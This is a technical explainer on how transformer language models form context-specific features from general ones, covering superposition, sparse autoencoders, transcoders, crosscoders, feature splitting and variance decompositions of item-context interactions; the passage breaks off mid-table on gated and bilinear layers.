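# How transformer weights turn general features into context-specific ones

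## General and context-specific features in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It converts text into vectors of numbers, transforms them in a series of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, describe the computation in these layers in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) that represents a property of the input or the coming output, such as that the passage is in Arabic script or that a noun comes next.

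A general feature is active for a thing in any context, while a context-specific feature is active for it in only one kind of context. For example, a model can have one feature for the colour green and another for green written as a hex code, the notation web pages use for colours. It is not obvious why a model would have both, or how the context-specific feature relates to the general one.

### The residual stream, attention and the MLP

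A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. The model then carries one running vector per token position through to the output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

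A layer makes two such additions, one from attention and one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). If x is the stream at one position when the layer begins, then

m = x + the summed outputs of the attention heads

x′ = m + MLP(m)

and x′ goes on to the next layer. Components that act earlier in this order are upstream, and those that act later are downstream.

Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. Without it, and leaving position aside, the vector for "the" would be the same in a physics paper as in a recipe. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, applies a fixed linear map to their vectors, and adds the weighted result to the stream at the current position. One pair of matrices determines the weights, and a separate pair determines what the head copies. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), informal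 notes by the AI company's interpretability team, describes this copying in terms of features. A head may take a feature for X at one token and write "the previous token was X" at the next, or it may write "say X", which makes the model more likely to output X.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers are the neurons, and an MLP typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. The nonlinear function lets a neuron stay at zero for "the" alone or a physics context alone but become active when both are present, whereas an MLP without it could only add up the effects of its inputs.

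### Features as directions

Most neurons represent more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which may involve many neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Only the step from feature strengths to the activation vector has to be linear, so a feature can itself be a complicated function of the text. Defining a feature is harder, and the paper considers three working definitions without insisting on any of them.

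A 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more if they may overlap slightly. Superposition uses such overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

When features overlap, activating one makes the others appear slightly active too. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active, because few of them are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off with toy networks that had to pass 20 features through 5 dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more than five,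 at first by placing pairs of them in exactly opposite directions. Results from toy networks cannot prove that language models do the same, but the standard tools for finding features rely on the assumption that they do.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

Those tools learn a dictionary, a set of features with which researchers can rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few active ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its dictionary by reconstructing a model's activations. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

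f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here x is an activation vector from the model, f is the list of feature activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and b and c are constant offsets. Row i of the matrix E is the encoder vector of feature i, and the component of x along this direction determines whether the feature is active. Column i of D is its decoder vector, the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations in f. The penalty makes most entries of f zero on any given token.

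A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them. He attributes the difference to their functions, because the decoder vector approximates the feature's direction in the model, while the encoder vector has to detect the feature with as little interference as possible from similar ones. A general feature and a specific one can therefore be compared by their encoder vectors or by their decoder vectors, and the two comparisons can give different results.

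Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same two formulas with a different target. Their transcoder receives an MLP's input as x and learns to produce the MLP's output as x̂. SAE features describe the activations at one place in the network, while transcoder features approximate the MLP's computation, which makes it easy to measure how features connect. An upstream feature with decoder vector d contributes its activation times the dot product d · e to a downstream feature with encoder vector e. That dot product is the virtual weight between the two features. It depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input, and only the upstream activation varies from text to text. Paths through an attention head need an extra term for what the head copies and how strongly it attends.

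Transcoders come in two main forms. A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set of them with 163,840 features each. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the other form, a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of each later layer.

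The choice of tool can affect how general the features look. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and tried to interpret them without knowing which were which. They succeeded with 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features. With samples this small and features labeled by eye, the gap is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that the mix of general and specific features in one dictionary reflects the model alone.

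A crosscoder covers several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, present SAEs and transcoders as special cases of this design. In its basic form the encoder adds up inputs from all the layers, and each feature has one decoder vector per layer:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₖ = Dₖ f + cₖ

The subscripts number the layers, but they can also number different models, which lets researchers compare a model with a retrained version of itself. In either case, the crosscoder treats features as the same if they are active on the same text, even if their directions differ between layers or models.

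When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it. Their decoder vectors were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even through layers where the feature remained strong. So an upstream feature and a downstream one may represent the same thing even if they point in different directions.

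### The many features for "the"

The puzzle about context-specific features goes back to work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied roughly the simplest language model that contains an MLP. It has one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, then trained a series of SAEs on 8 billion vectors of its neuron activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

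Many of the resulting features responded to a particular token in a particular context, such as the character "<" in HTML or the word "the" in mathematical prose. Separate features for "die" in German and English text make sense, because it is an article in German and an unrelated word in English. But "the" has the same function in physics as in mathematics, and one of the larger dictionaries still had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues had not expected to find this in a one-layer model.

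The features also differ in their effects. In the smallest dictionary, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". It is most active on "the", but it is also active on "special" and "this", which can introduce a noun phrase too. The label "'the' in mathematics" describes the feature by its input, but one could equally describe it by its output, as a feature for an upcoming mathematical noun phrase.

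The number of such features depends on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, several narrower features replace one broad one, a pattern Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting. Their main example is base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features had a single base64 feature, apparently active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

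Of the three features in the middle dictionary, one responds mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The letter and digit features predict largely the same next tokens, but the digit feature gives much lower scores to further digits. This is probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is not followed by another. The three decoder vectors are close together. The encoder vectors are also similar but further apart, which helps the SAE distinguish the three cases.

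The feature for "the" in mathematical prose splits in a similar way. In the dictionary with 16,384 features, one version is for machine learning and makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to follow "the". Another is for abstract algebra and topology and promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and a third is for gravitation and field theory and promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Features can merge as well as split between a smaller dictionary and a larger one, so the refinement does not form a neat tree. But related features do cluster, with small angles between their decoder vectors, whereas earlier toy models had suggested that features in superposition push one another apart and end up roughly evenly spaced.

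Splitting also occurs in larger models. Anthropic later extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found them far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. But Ameisen and colleagues still found specific features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, but each candidate was active on only some of them. The features also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew.

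A related error is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate in certain cases because a specific feature represents its direction instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The feature looks general unless someone tests it on one of those two cities.

### What remains unexplained

A context-specific feature, such as the feature for "the" in physics, could be represented in two ways. It might be just the direction for "the" plus the direction for physics, which Bricken and colleagues call a compositional code. Or it might have a direction of its own, which makes it part of a local code. They suspect that the model uses a local code to some extent, because it permits better predictions. In a compositional code, the scores for the next token would be the sum of one set of scores for words that follow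 "the" and another for words that occur in physics. A sharper prediction than that sum needs a separate direction. This explains why a local code would be useful to the model, but it doesn't show that the model has one, particularly since the SAE's sparsity penalty also favours local codes.

To produce a context-specific feature, attention has to bring information about the context to the token, and some later step has to respond to the token and the context together. The nonlinear function in the MLP is an obvious candidate for that step. We still need to find the weights that produce the feature and explain why training created them when a general feature was already available.

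The remaining question is where in the network the specific feature differs from the general one. This question does not arise in the one-layer model, which has only one MLP. In a model with dozens of layers, the specific feature might branch off from the general one at some layer, or the two might form separately from the same upstream inputs.

None of these questions has a settled answer. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in any deep sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Three years later, there is still no standard way to tell when the effects of features simply add. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) observes that the usual tests of SAEs cover reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, but do not establish when the effects of features studied one by one will combine into a faithful joint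 explanation.

A developer might monitor a model by watching for one feature, or change the model's behaviour by turning that feature up or down. Either way, the developer needs to know whether the feature covers every context or only one. A monitor built on a feature for password requests would miss a request in an ordinary e-mail if the feature were active only in computer code. An edit can fail for the same reason. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a model still answered that grass is green after researchers inhibited a "green" feature that turned out to concern hex codes.

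## The mathematical form of a context-specific feature

Compositional and local codes are two extremes, with several formulas between them. For a feature such as green in computer code, the formula affects what a later layer can read from the vector. It also affects whether we can work out how a model represents a new colour in code just from how it represents that colour in prose.

### Four candidate forms

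Let v(i, c) be a model's activation vector for item i in context c, averaged over many texts. In the simplest form it is a plain sum of a vector for the item and a vector for the context:

v(i, c) = a(i) + b(c)

If the pair also has something of its own, the formula gains an interaction term p(i, c):

v(i, c) = a(i) + b(c) + p(i, c)

This formula fits any set of vectors if p is unrestricted, so the empirical question is how large p is and what direction it points in.

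Alternatively, the context could multiply the item:

v(i, c) = s(c) a(i)

Here s(c) is a number. If it is 2, the context doubles the item's vector. If it is 1 in some contexts and 0 in others, the context turns the vector on or off.

The remaining form treats the general feature as a parent and the specific one as its child:

v(child) = v(parent) + o, with o perpendicular to v(parent)

In this form, the specific vector is the general vector plus a perpendicular remainder. The only substantive claim is that the general vector's coefficient is exactly 1, since any vector can be written as some multiple of another plus a perpendicular remainder.

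A linear readout takes the dot product of a vector with a fixed direction, such as a linear probe's direction or the encoder vector of a later feature. The table compares what the four forms imply for such a readout and for an item that nobody has observed in a given context.

| Form | Linear readout | New item in a known context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Green and red differ by the same amount in every context | Predictable: add the context vector to the item vector |
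| Sum plus interaction | Can respond to one pair and give zero for the others | Only partly predictable, because the pair has its own term |
| Product | Every readout grows or shrinks by the same factor | Predictable: multiply the item vector by the context's factor |
| Parent plus perpendicular offset | Same value for parent and child along the parent vector; zero for the parent along the offset | The parent's part is predictable, but the offset is not unless items share it |

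Suppose a readout gives 4 for green in prose, 8 for green in code and 3 for blue in prose. A plain sum implies 7 for blue in code, because moving to code adds 4. A product implies 6, because moving to code doubles the value. A sum with an interaction term allows any value for blue in code.

No linear readout of a plain sum can be positive for green in code and zero for green in prose, red in prose and red in code. A later neuron can still detect green in code from the sum because it applies a nonlinear function.

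Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey older proposals for combining vectors, and two of these extend the forms above. One is a sum in which a fixed matrix A first transforms one of the vectors:

r = x + A y

An attention head does something similar when it copies the features y of an earlier token to the current token, which has its own features x. The concept green then has two directions, one for "this token is green" and one for "the previous token was green", and a dictionary would list both. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They could look like context-specific versions of a feature even though the representation is a sum with no interaction. They could also mislead someone who wants to control the model. For instance, a probe might detect toxic text through the copied direction alone while the next word depends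 mainly on the original direction, so subtracting the copy would change little.

The other proposal is the outer product, which multiplies every coordinate of the item vector by every coordinate of the context vector. Two vectors of n numbers give n² products, which a network would have to compress back into n dimensions. With m item features and m context features, up to m² pairs could each have a direction. Only someone who knew how the network did the compression could predict the direction for a new pair. Wattenberg and Viégas speculate that this scheme would produce features like those Bricken and colleagues found, such as one for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. The evidence that real networks use outer products is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and some signs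 of related structure in recurrent networks, an older type of language model.

### The geometry of parent and child concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived the perpendicular offset from a definition of what it means to represent a concept, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Their theory concerns the last step of a language model, where the model compares its final vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. Tokens with a larger dot product get a higher probability. A concept corresponds to a set of tokens. Mammal is subordinate to animal because every token for a mammal is also a token for an animal.

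By their definition, a vector represents "animal" only if adding it to the final vector makes animal words more likely without affecting other choices, such as the odds of a mammal against a bird. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, since otherwise adding the vector would favour some animals over others. All other words share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. These values give the vector a definite length as well as a direction, so it makes sense to subtract one concept's vector from another's.

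If such vectors exist for both concepts, the theorem states that

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

where each word stands for its vector. The proof is short. Adding the difference between the mammal and animal vectors shifts probability from other animals to mammals and affects nothing else. This is a choice among animals, and the animal vector must leave such choices alone, so the two vectors have to be perpendicular. Similar reasoning shows that the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between bird and mammal, and that the step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to dog.

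Park and colleagues measure the theorem's angles after whitening the unembeddings, which means subtracting their average and rescaling the space so that they vary equally in all directions.

They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and checked it on the rest. The theory requires members of a category to score 1 and other words to score 0. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosine similarity between each parent vector and the offset to its child was close to zero, as the theorem requires.

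As expected, adding the vector for "animal rather than plant" raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. The results for LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, were largely the same.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that this pattern reveals anything about trained models. It reports the same geometry for categories made of random objects, for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and for unembeddings from a model without any training. The explanation is that whitened token vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another anyway, and then any invented hierarchy fits the theorem. Take three perpendicular vectors of length 1, let the parent be their average and let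 the child be one of them. The dot product of child and parent is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the parent with itself. The offset is therefore perpendicular to the parent, however meaningless the category. (The post uses the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, and for the sum this particular relation fails.)

Park and colleagues ran a control relevant to this objection, in which they shuffled the unembeddings among the words. The offsets were still perpendicular, which confirms that overlap between the word lists can produce the effect alone. They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosine similarity moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled unembeddings but stayed near zero for the real ones. The words in a real category evidently share a component that does not depend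 on which of them are sampled. This supports a common parent vector, although the offsets are perpendicular only after whitening.

A pattern can be real without coming from a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assumed only that two words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. They used a simple exponential decay with distance to construct word vectors whose parent-child offsets are also almost perpendicular, though not exactly perpendicular even without noise.

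These results are about different kinds of words at the last layer. Green in prose and green in code are instead the same concept in two settings, and such features usually appear in the middle of a network. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of inner layers as an open question. If their form held in those layers, the cosine similarity between the specific and general vectors would equal the length of the general vector divided by the length of the specific one. A specific feature with a long offset could then contain all of the general feature and still have a low cosine similarity to it.

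### Separating item, context and interaction

To measure an interaction, one first needs a rule for what counts as the item's contribution and what counts as the context's. The standard rule comes from analysis of variance and uses averages. Let M[i, c] be the average activation vector for item i in context c, and suppose every item occurs in every context. Then define

mean = the average of all the M[i, c]

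item(i) = the average of M[i, c] over contexts, minus the mean

context(c) = the average of M[i, c] over items, minus the mean

interaction(i, c) = M[i, c] − mean − item(i) − context(c)

Rearranging the last line gives

M[i, c] = mean + item(i) + context(c) + interaction(i, c)

This equation holds by construction for any data. The item effects sum to zero, as do the context effects, and the interactions sum to zero for each item and for each context. The cross terms therefore cancel when we square the deviations from the mean and sum them over all pairs. The total variation is then exactly the sum of an item part, a context part and an interaction part, so each part has a well-defined share.

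The calculation works on each coordinate separately, so a single coordinate is enough for an example. Suppose its average values are these:

| | Prose | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The mean is 4. The item effects are +2 for green and −2 for red, and the context effects are −1 for prose and +1 for code. Without an interaction, green in code would be 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The actual value is 8, so the interaction is +1. The same calculation gives −1 for green in prose, +1 for red in prose and −1 for red in code.

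To find each share of the variation, we square the effects and sum them over the four pairs. The item effects give 4 × 2² = 16, the context effects 4 × 1² = 4 and the interactions 4 × 1² = 4. The total is 24, which is also the sum of the squared deviations from the mean (0 + 16 + 4 + 4). The item therefore accounts for 4/6 of the variation, and the context and the interaction for 1/6 each.

These shares describe the activations, not how the network produced them. A network could produce the same table if green always contributed 4, red always contributed 2, and one extra neuron added 4 for green in code. That network has no separate code signal on this coordinate, yet the decomposition shows a context effect because averaging splits the neuron's 4 units evenly, giving 1 each to the mean, green, code and the interaction. A strong context-specific feature can therefore produce a modest interaction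 share.

The direction of the interaction carries further information. Under a plain sum the interaction is zero. Under a product, a little algebra gives

item(i) = s̄ (a(i) − ā)

interaction(i, c) = (s(c) − s̄)(a(i) − ā)

where s̄ and ā are averages. Both are multiples of the same vector, so if a context merely scales the items, the interaction stays within the directions of the item effects. If the pair has a direction of its own, most of the interaction should lie outside them.

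A measured interaction share can be compared with the share expected if there were no regularity, meaning that every item-context pair had an unrelated random vector. For I items and C contexts, that expected share is (I − 1)(C − 1)/(IC − 1), which is about one half for many items in two contexts.

### Words in different grammatical classes

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to language models in *Everyone Was Right*. Their items are words, and their contexts are grammatical classes (noun or verb in one test, subject or object in the other). The interaction for "walk" as a verb is whatever the model represents about it beyond what "walk" has in both classes and what verbs have in common. These contexts are narrower than computer code or physics prose, and the analysis treats the surrounding sentence only as noise.

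Each M[i, c] is noisy because it is an average over a limited number of sentences. The sampling error differs from pair to pair, so it looks like an interaction, and squaring it gives a positive value even when the true value is zero. To correct for this, Houghton and colleagues randomly split the sentences for each pair into two halves, run the decomposition on each, and measure a component by the dot product of its two estimates instead of the squared length of one. The true component is present in both halves, while the errors are independent and cancel on average. They repeat this with 200 random splits and count a component as present if the 95% interval excludes zero.

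The estimate was checked on 252,000 sets of artificial vectors with known components. With 24 observations per pair and a true interaction share of 0.100, the median estimate was 0.1007. When there was no true interaction, the method still found an interaction in about 5% of cases, as expected for a 95% interval. Raising the variation between sentences to fifty times the variation between pairs barely changed the estimates.

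Next, the researchers trained small networks on artificial languages to find out when an interaction arises. Each language had 60 word forms and four classes, and every form occurred 24 times in each class, each time in a different context from a pool of 400. The scores for the next token were a weighted sum of the effects of the form, the class, the form-class pair and the context. By changing these weights, the researchers could make the interaction strong or remove it. Each network had one hidden layer of 8 to 256 neurons, with either ReLU or no nonlinear function. The experiment included 37,800 training runs.

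Wider layers represented more of the interaction in the language. ReLU networks also formed a small interaction when the language had none. In the widest layer, its median share was only 0.0056, but the interval excluded zero in 45% of runs instead of the expected 5%. Networks without a nonlinear function cannot do this, because a linear function of a sum is still a sum. A very small interaction in a language model could therefore be a by-product of its nonlinear functions rather than something specific the model has learned about a pair.

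The main experiment used six pretrained transformers with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three are OPT-BabyLM models, trained on about 3 billion tokens of the kind of language available to children, and three are Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text. The sentences came from six collections of English text with grammatical annotations, about 706,000 words in total. Houghton and colleagues kept only word forms that occurred at least ten times in each of the two classes being compared, which left 78 forms for noun and verb and 49 for subject and object. They recorded the residual stream at each of these words after every layer.

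At layer 0, before any attention, the interaction accounted for between 0.0009 and 0.0088 of the variation between word-class pairs. A small share is expected there because "walk" has the same embedding whether it is a noun or a verb. By the final layer, the share rose to between 0.0455 and 0.2449, depending on the model and test. The class effect also increased with depth. The table gives the final-layer shares from a single run of the estimate, which differ slightly from the medians above.

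| Test | Models | Item | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | OPT-BabyLM | 0.810–0.843 | 0.049–0.069 | 0.099–0.126 |
| Noun or verb | Pythia | 0.656–0.688 | 0.077–0.095 | 0.235–0.248 |
| Subject or object | OPT-BabyLM | 0.890–0.903 | 0.039–0.050 | 0.047–0.067 |
| Subject or object | Pythia | 0.828–0.838 | 0.074–0.078 | 0.088–0.094 |

The word accounts for the largest share in every case. For nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the class effect, and in the Pythia models it reaches about half of what unrelated random vectors would give. Houghton and colleagues suggest this is because part of speech is more closely tied to individual words than grammatical role is. Meaning may also contribute, since a word such as "park" means something different as a verb, whereas a noun usually keeps its meaning when it moves from subject to object. All these shares leave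 out the variation between sentences, which makes up 56% to 72% of the total variation in the vectors at the last layer. The interaction explains only 2% to 8% of that total.

The directions of the components rule out the simplest product, a scaling of the item effects, because scaling would keep the interaction within the space that those effects span. Only 0.106 to 0.239 of the interaction lies in the space spanned by the item and class effects together for nouns and verbs, and 0.071 to 0.179 for subjects and objects. This overlap is still 3.5 to 11.2 times what a randomly oriented space would give, so the interaction is not independent of the general components. The item and class effects are almost perpendicular to each other, since removing the class direction leaves more than 99% of the item effect.

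Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction from every vector to see what the rest contained, then trained a probe for each word to tell its uses in one class from its uses in the other. In the largest models, the probes were right 90% to 94% of the time for nouns and verbs and 80% to 84% for subjects and objects, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models represent a word's class partly in a way that differs from word to word.

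The interaction could come partly from neighbouring words, since the same word has different neighbours in its two classes. "Walk" may follow "a" as a noun and "to" as a verb, and attention could carry that information over. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map on words outside the test set to predict each word's vector from the preceding word's vector. These predictions explained 8% to 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer, and a nonlinear map changed that by at most 3 percentage points. The rest seems to depend on how the model processes the particular word. But the maps use only the preceding word's vector, so they could miss information that attention brings in from further back.

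### Tasks and tokens that add

A different study reached a more favourable conclusion about plain sums. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from several hidden sources. The model has to infer from the sequence which source it comes from, and the researchers call the source the task. A task vector is the average activation for one task minus the average over all tasks. Their hypothesis, additive separability, is that after a long enough sequence

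activation ≈ mean + task vector + token vector

with a negligible interaction between the task and the current token. The task plays the part of the context here, and the token that of the item.

They tested this with three tasks at a time. In one experiment each task was a biased six-sided die, and the sequence consisted of its rolls. In another, each task was a Markov chain on six symbols, which is a table that gives the probabilities of the next symbol for each current one. A third used linear regression, in which the model sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to infer the rule that connects them. Yan and colleagues then calculated the interaction's share of the variation between task-token pairs at the end of the sequence:

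| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov chains | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

For linear regression in a 16-layer network, the interaction's share of the variation rose from less than 0.001 at layer 4 to 0.117 at layer 14. Yan and colleagues conclude that the additive model holds because the interaction is small in most layers. That describes the dice and the earlier layers fairly well, but in the last layer of the Markov model the interaction accounts for more than half of the variation.

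The difference between dice and Markov chains follows from what the models have to predict. The next roll of a die depends on which die it is and not on the last roll, so a model can keep the task and the current token as separate terms. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends on the current symbol according to the table for that task, so the model needs the combination of task and symbol. The researchers drew each row of each table independently, so no sum of a task effect and a symbol effect can reproduce the rows. With three tasks and six symbols, unrelated random vectors would have an expected interaction share of 10/17, or 0.59, and the share in the last layer is close to that.

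The Markov model seems to infer the task and carry the current symbol separately at first, and to combine them only when it prepares its output. An intervention supports the first half of this account. The researchers replaced the task part of the activations with a mixture of task vectors they chose, regardless of the current symbol. The model's predictions moved towards the correct ones for that mixture, and their average divergence from those correct predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. At that stage, the task vector can evidently be changed independently of the symbol, although the final layers then form a large interaction between the two.

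The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both measure the interaction as a share of the variation between pairs, and both find almost none at the start of the network. Yan and colleagues base their general claims on the middle layers, while Houghton and colleagues find the largest shares at the end. One study uses three artificial tasks with six symbols, which are much simpler than the other's 78 English words, whose two uses can differ in meaning. English also resembles the Markov chains more than the dice, because what follows "walk" as a noun is not just a blend of what follows "walk" in general and what follows nouns in general.

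By the same reasoning, a model that has to write colours in computer code should form an interaction between the colour and the notation. The hex code for green is 00FF00 and for red is FF0000, so the next characters depend on the colour and the notation together. A model that only had to track the colour and whether the text was code could use a sum.

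## How weights combine a feature with its context

A model usually forms such an interaction between an item and its context in two steps, first in attention and then in the MLP.

### How context reaches the token

At position n, an attention head adds this vector to the stream:

output(n) = Σᵢ α(n, i) V xᵢ

Here α(n, i) is the weight on source position i, and V is the linear map that determines what the head copies. The head computes one vector from the stream at position n and another from the stream at position i. The weight is the exponential of their dot product, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all positions so that the weights sum to 1. The weight therefore depends on both the current token and the earlier one, while the copied vector V xᵢ depends only on the earlier one. For example, a head might select positions with curly brackets and copy the feature "this is computer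 code" from them.

Attention alone can combine an item with its context if what a head attends to depends strongly on the current token. Suppose a head attends to the surrounding code only when the current token is a colour word. The vector for code then arrives at "green" but not at "the", so its presence depends on both the token and the context.

Other heads are much less selective. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, analysed six of the twelve heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. These heads spread their attention over a wide window of earlier tokens, and their attention weights depend only weakly on which words are there. Gibson approximated each attention weight as a factor for position times a factor for content, divided by the total that makes the weights sum to 1. This approximation misplaced only about 5% of the attention. For a given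 current token, the total varied little between texts, so Gibson could take it from a single calibration text.

With the totals fixed, each word in the vocabulary makes a fixed contribution to each MLP neuron. The combined effect of the six heads on neuron j is then roughly

cⱼ = Σᵢ (position weight of i) × (contribution of word i to neuron j)

The heads approximately compute a weighted word count. For one neuron, "Labour", "BBC" and "colour" make large positive contributions, while "color", "center" and "mom" make large negative ones, so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson found hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding text in this way, including some that were inactive on the calibration text. The approximation is less reliable for code, because a few heads give more weight to very common words such as "the", and code has an unusual number of them.

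### The threshold neuron

Let g be 1 if the general feature is active and 0 if not, and let c be the same for the context. A single neuron can detect the combination by adding the two and subtracting a threshold:

ReLU(g + c − 1)

The neuron outputs 1 if both g and c are present and 0 otherwise. In a transformer, the neuron's input weights are the sum of a direction that reads g from the residual stream and a direction that reads c, and its bias is −1. Many models use a smooth variant of ReLU, which makes the cutoff less sharp.

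Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the output of an MLP as a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σₖ aₖ oₖ

Here aₖ is the neuron's activation and oₖ is its column of output weights. When the neuron for green in code activates, it adds its vector oₖ to the stream, which still contains the directions for green and for code. If oₖ is a new direction, the result is a sum with an interaction term. If oₖ points along the direction for green, the neuron only makes green stronger in code. The same input weights can therefore produce either form, depending on the output weights.

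A model can also use a negative weight on the context to build a feature that responds to a thing everywhere except in that context. For example, ReLU(g − c) is 1 for green outside code and 0 for green in code.

The threshold works only if the neuron receives accurate values of g and c. With superposition, other active features add small errors to both. If g is 1 and c is 0 but the errors add 0.2, the neuron's activation is 0.2 instead of 0. A higher threshold helps. The function 2 × ReLU(g + c − 1.5) still outputs 1 when both features are present, and it outputs 0 when only one is, as long as the combined error is below 0.5.

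Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) made this requirement precise in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They call a set of features linearly represented with error ε if each has a direction whose dot product with the activation vector is within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input. This is stricter than the usual test for a linear probe, which only requires a boundary that separates the positive cases from the negative ones. They prove that two features can pass the probe test even though no single MLP layer can make their combination pass it. So even if one probe detects green and another detects code, the next layer may not be able to detect green in code.

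### Gated and bilinear layers

Many recent language models use a gated MLP. Each neuron then has two sets of input weights, w and v, and its activation is a product:

a = σ(w · x) (v · x)

In the common version, SwiGLU, σ is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. If w reads the context and v reads the general feature, the context acts as a gate that lets the general feature through.

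A bilinear layer leaves out σ, so the activation is (w · x)(v · x), which is g × c in this example. The table compares this activation with the threshold neuron's, including for inputs other than 0 and 1.

| g | c | Threshold: ReLU(g + c − 1) | Bilinear: g × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
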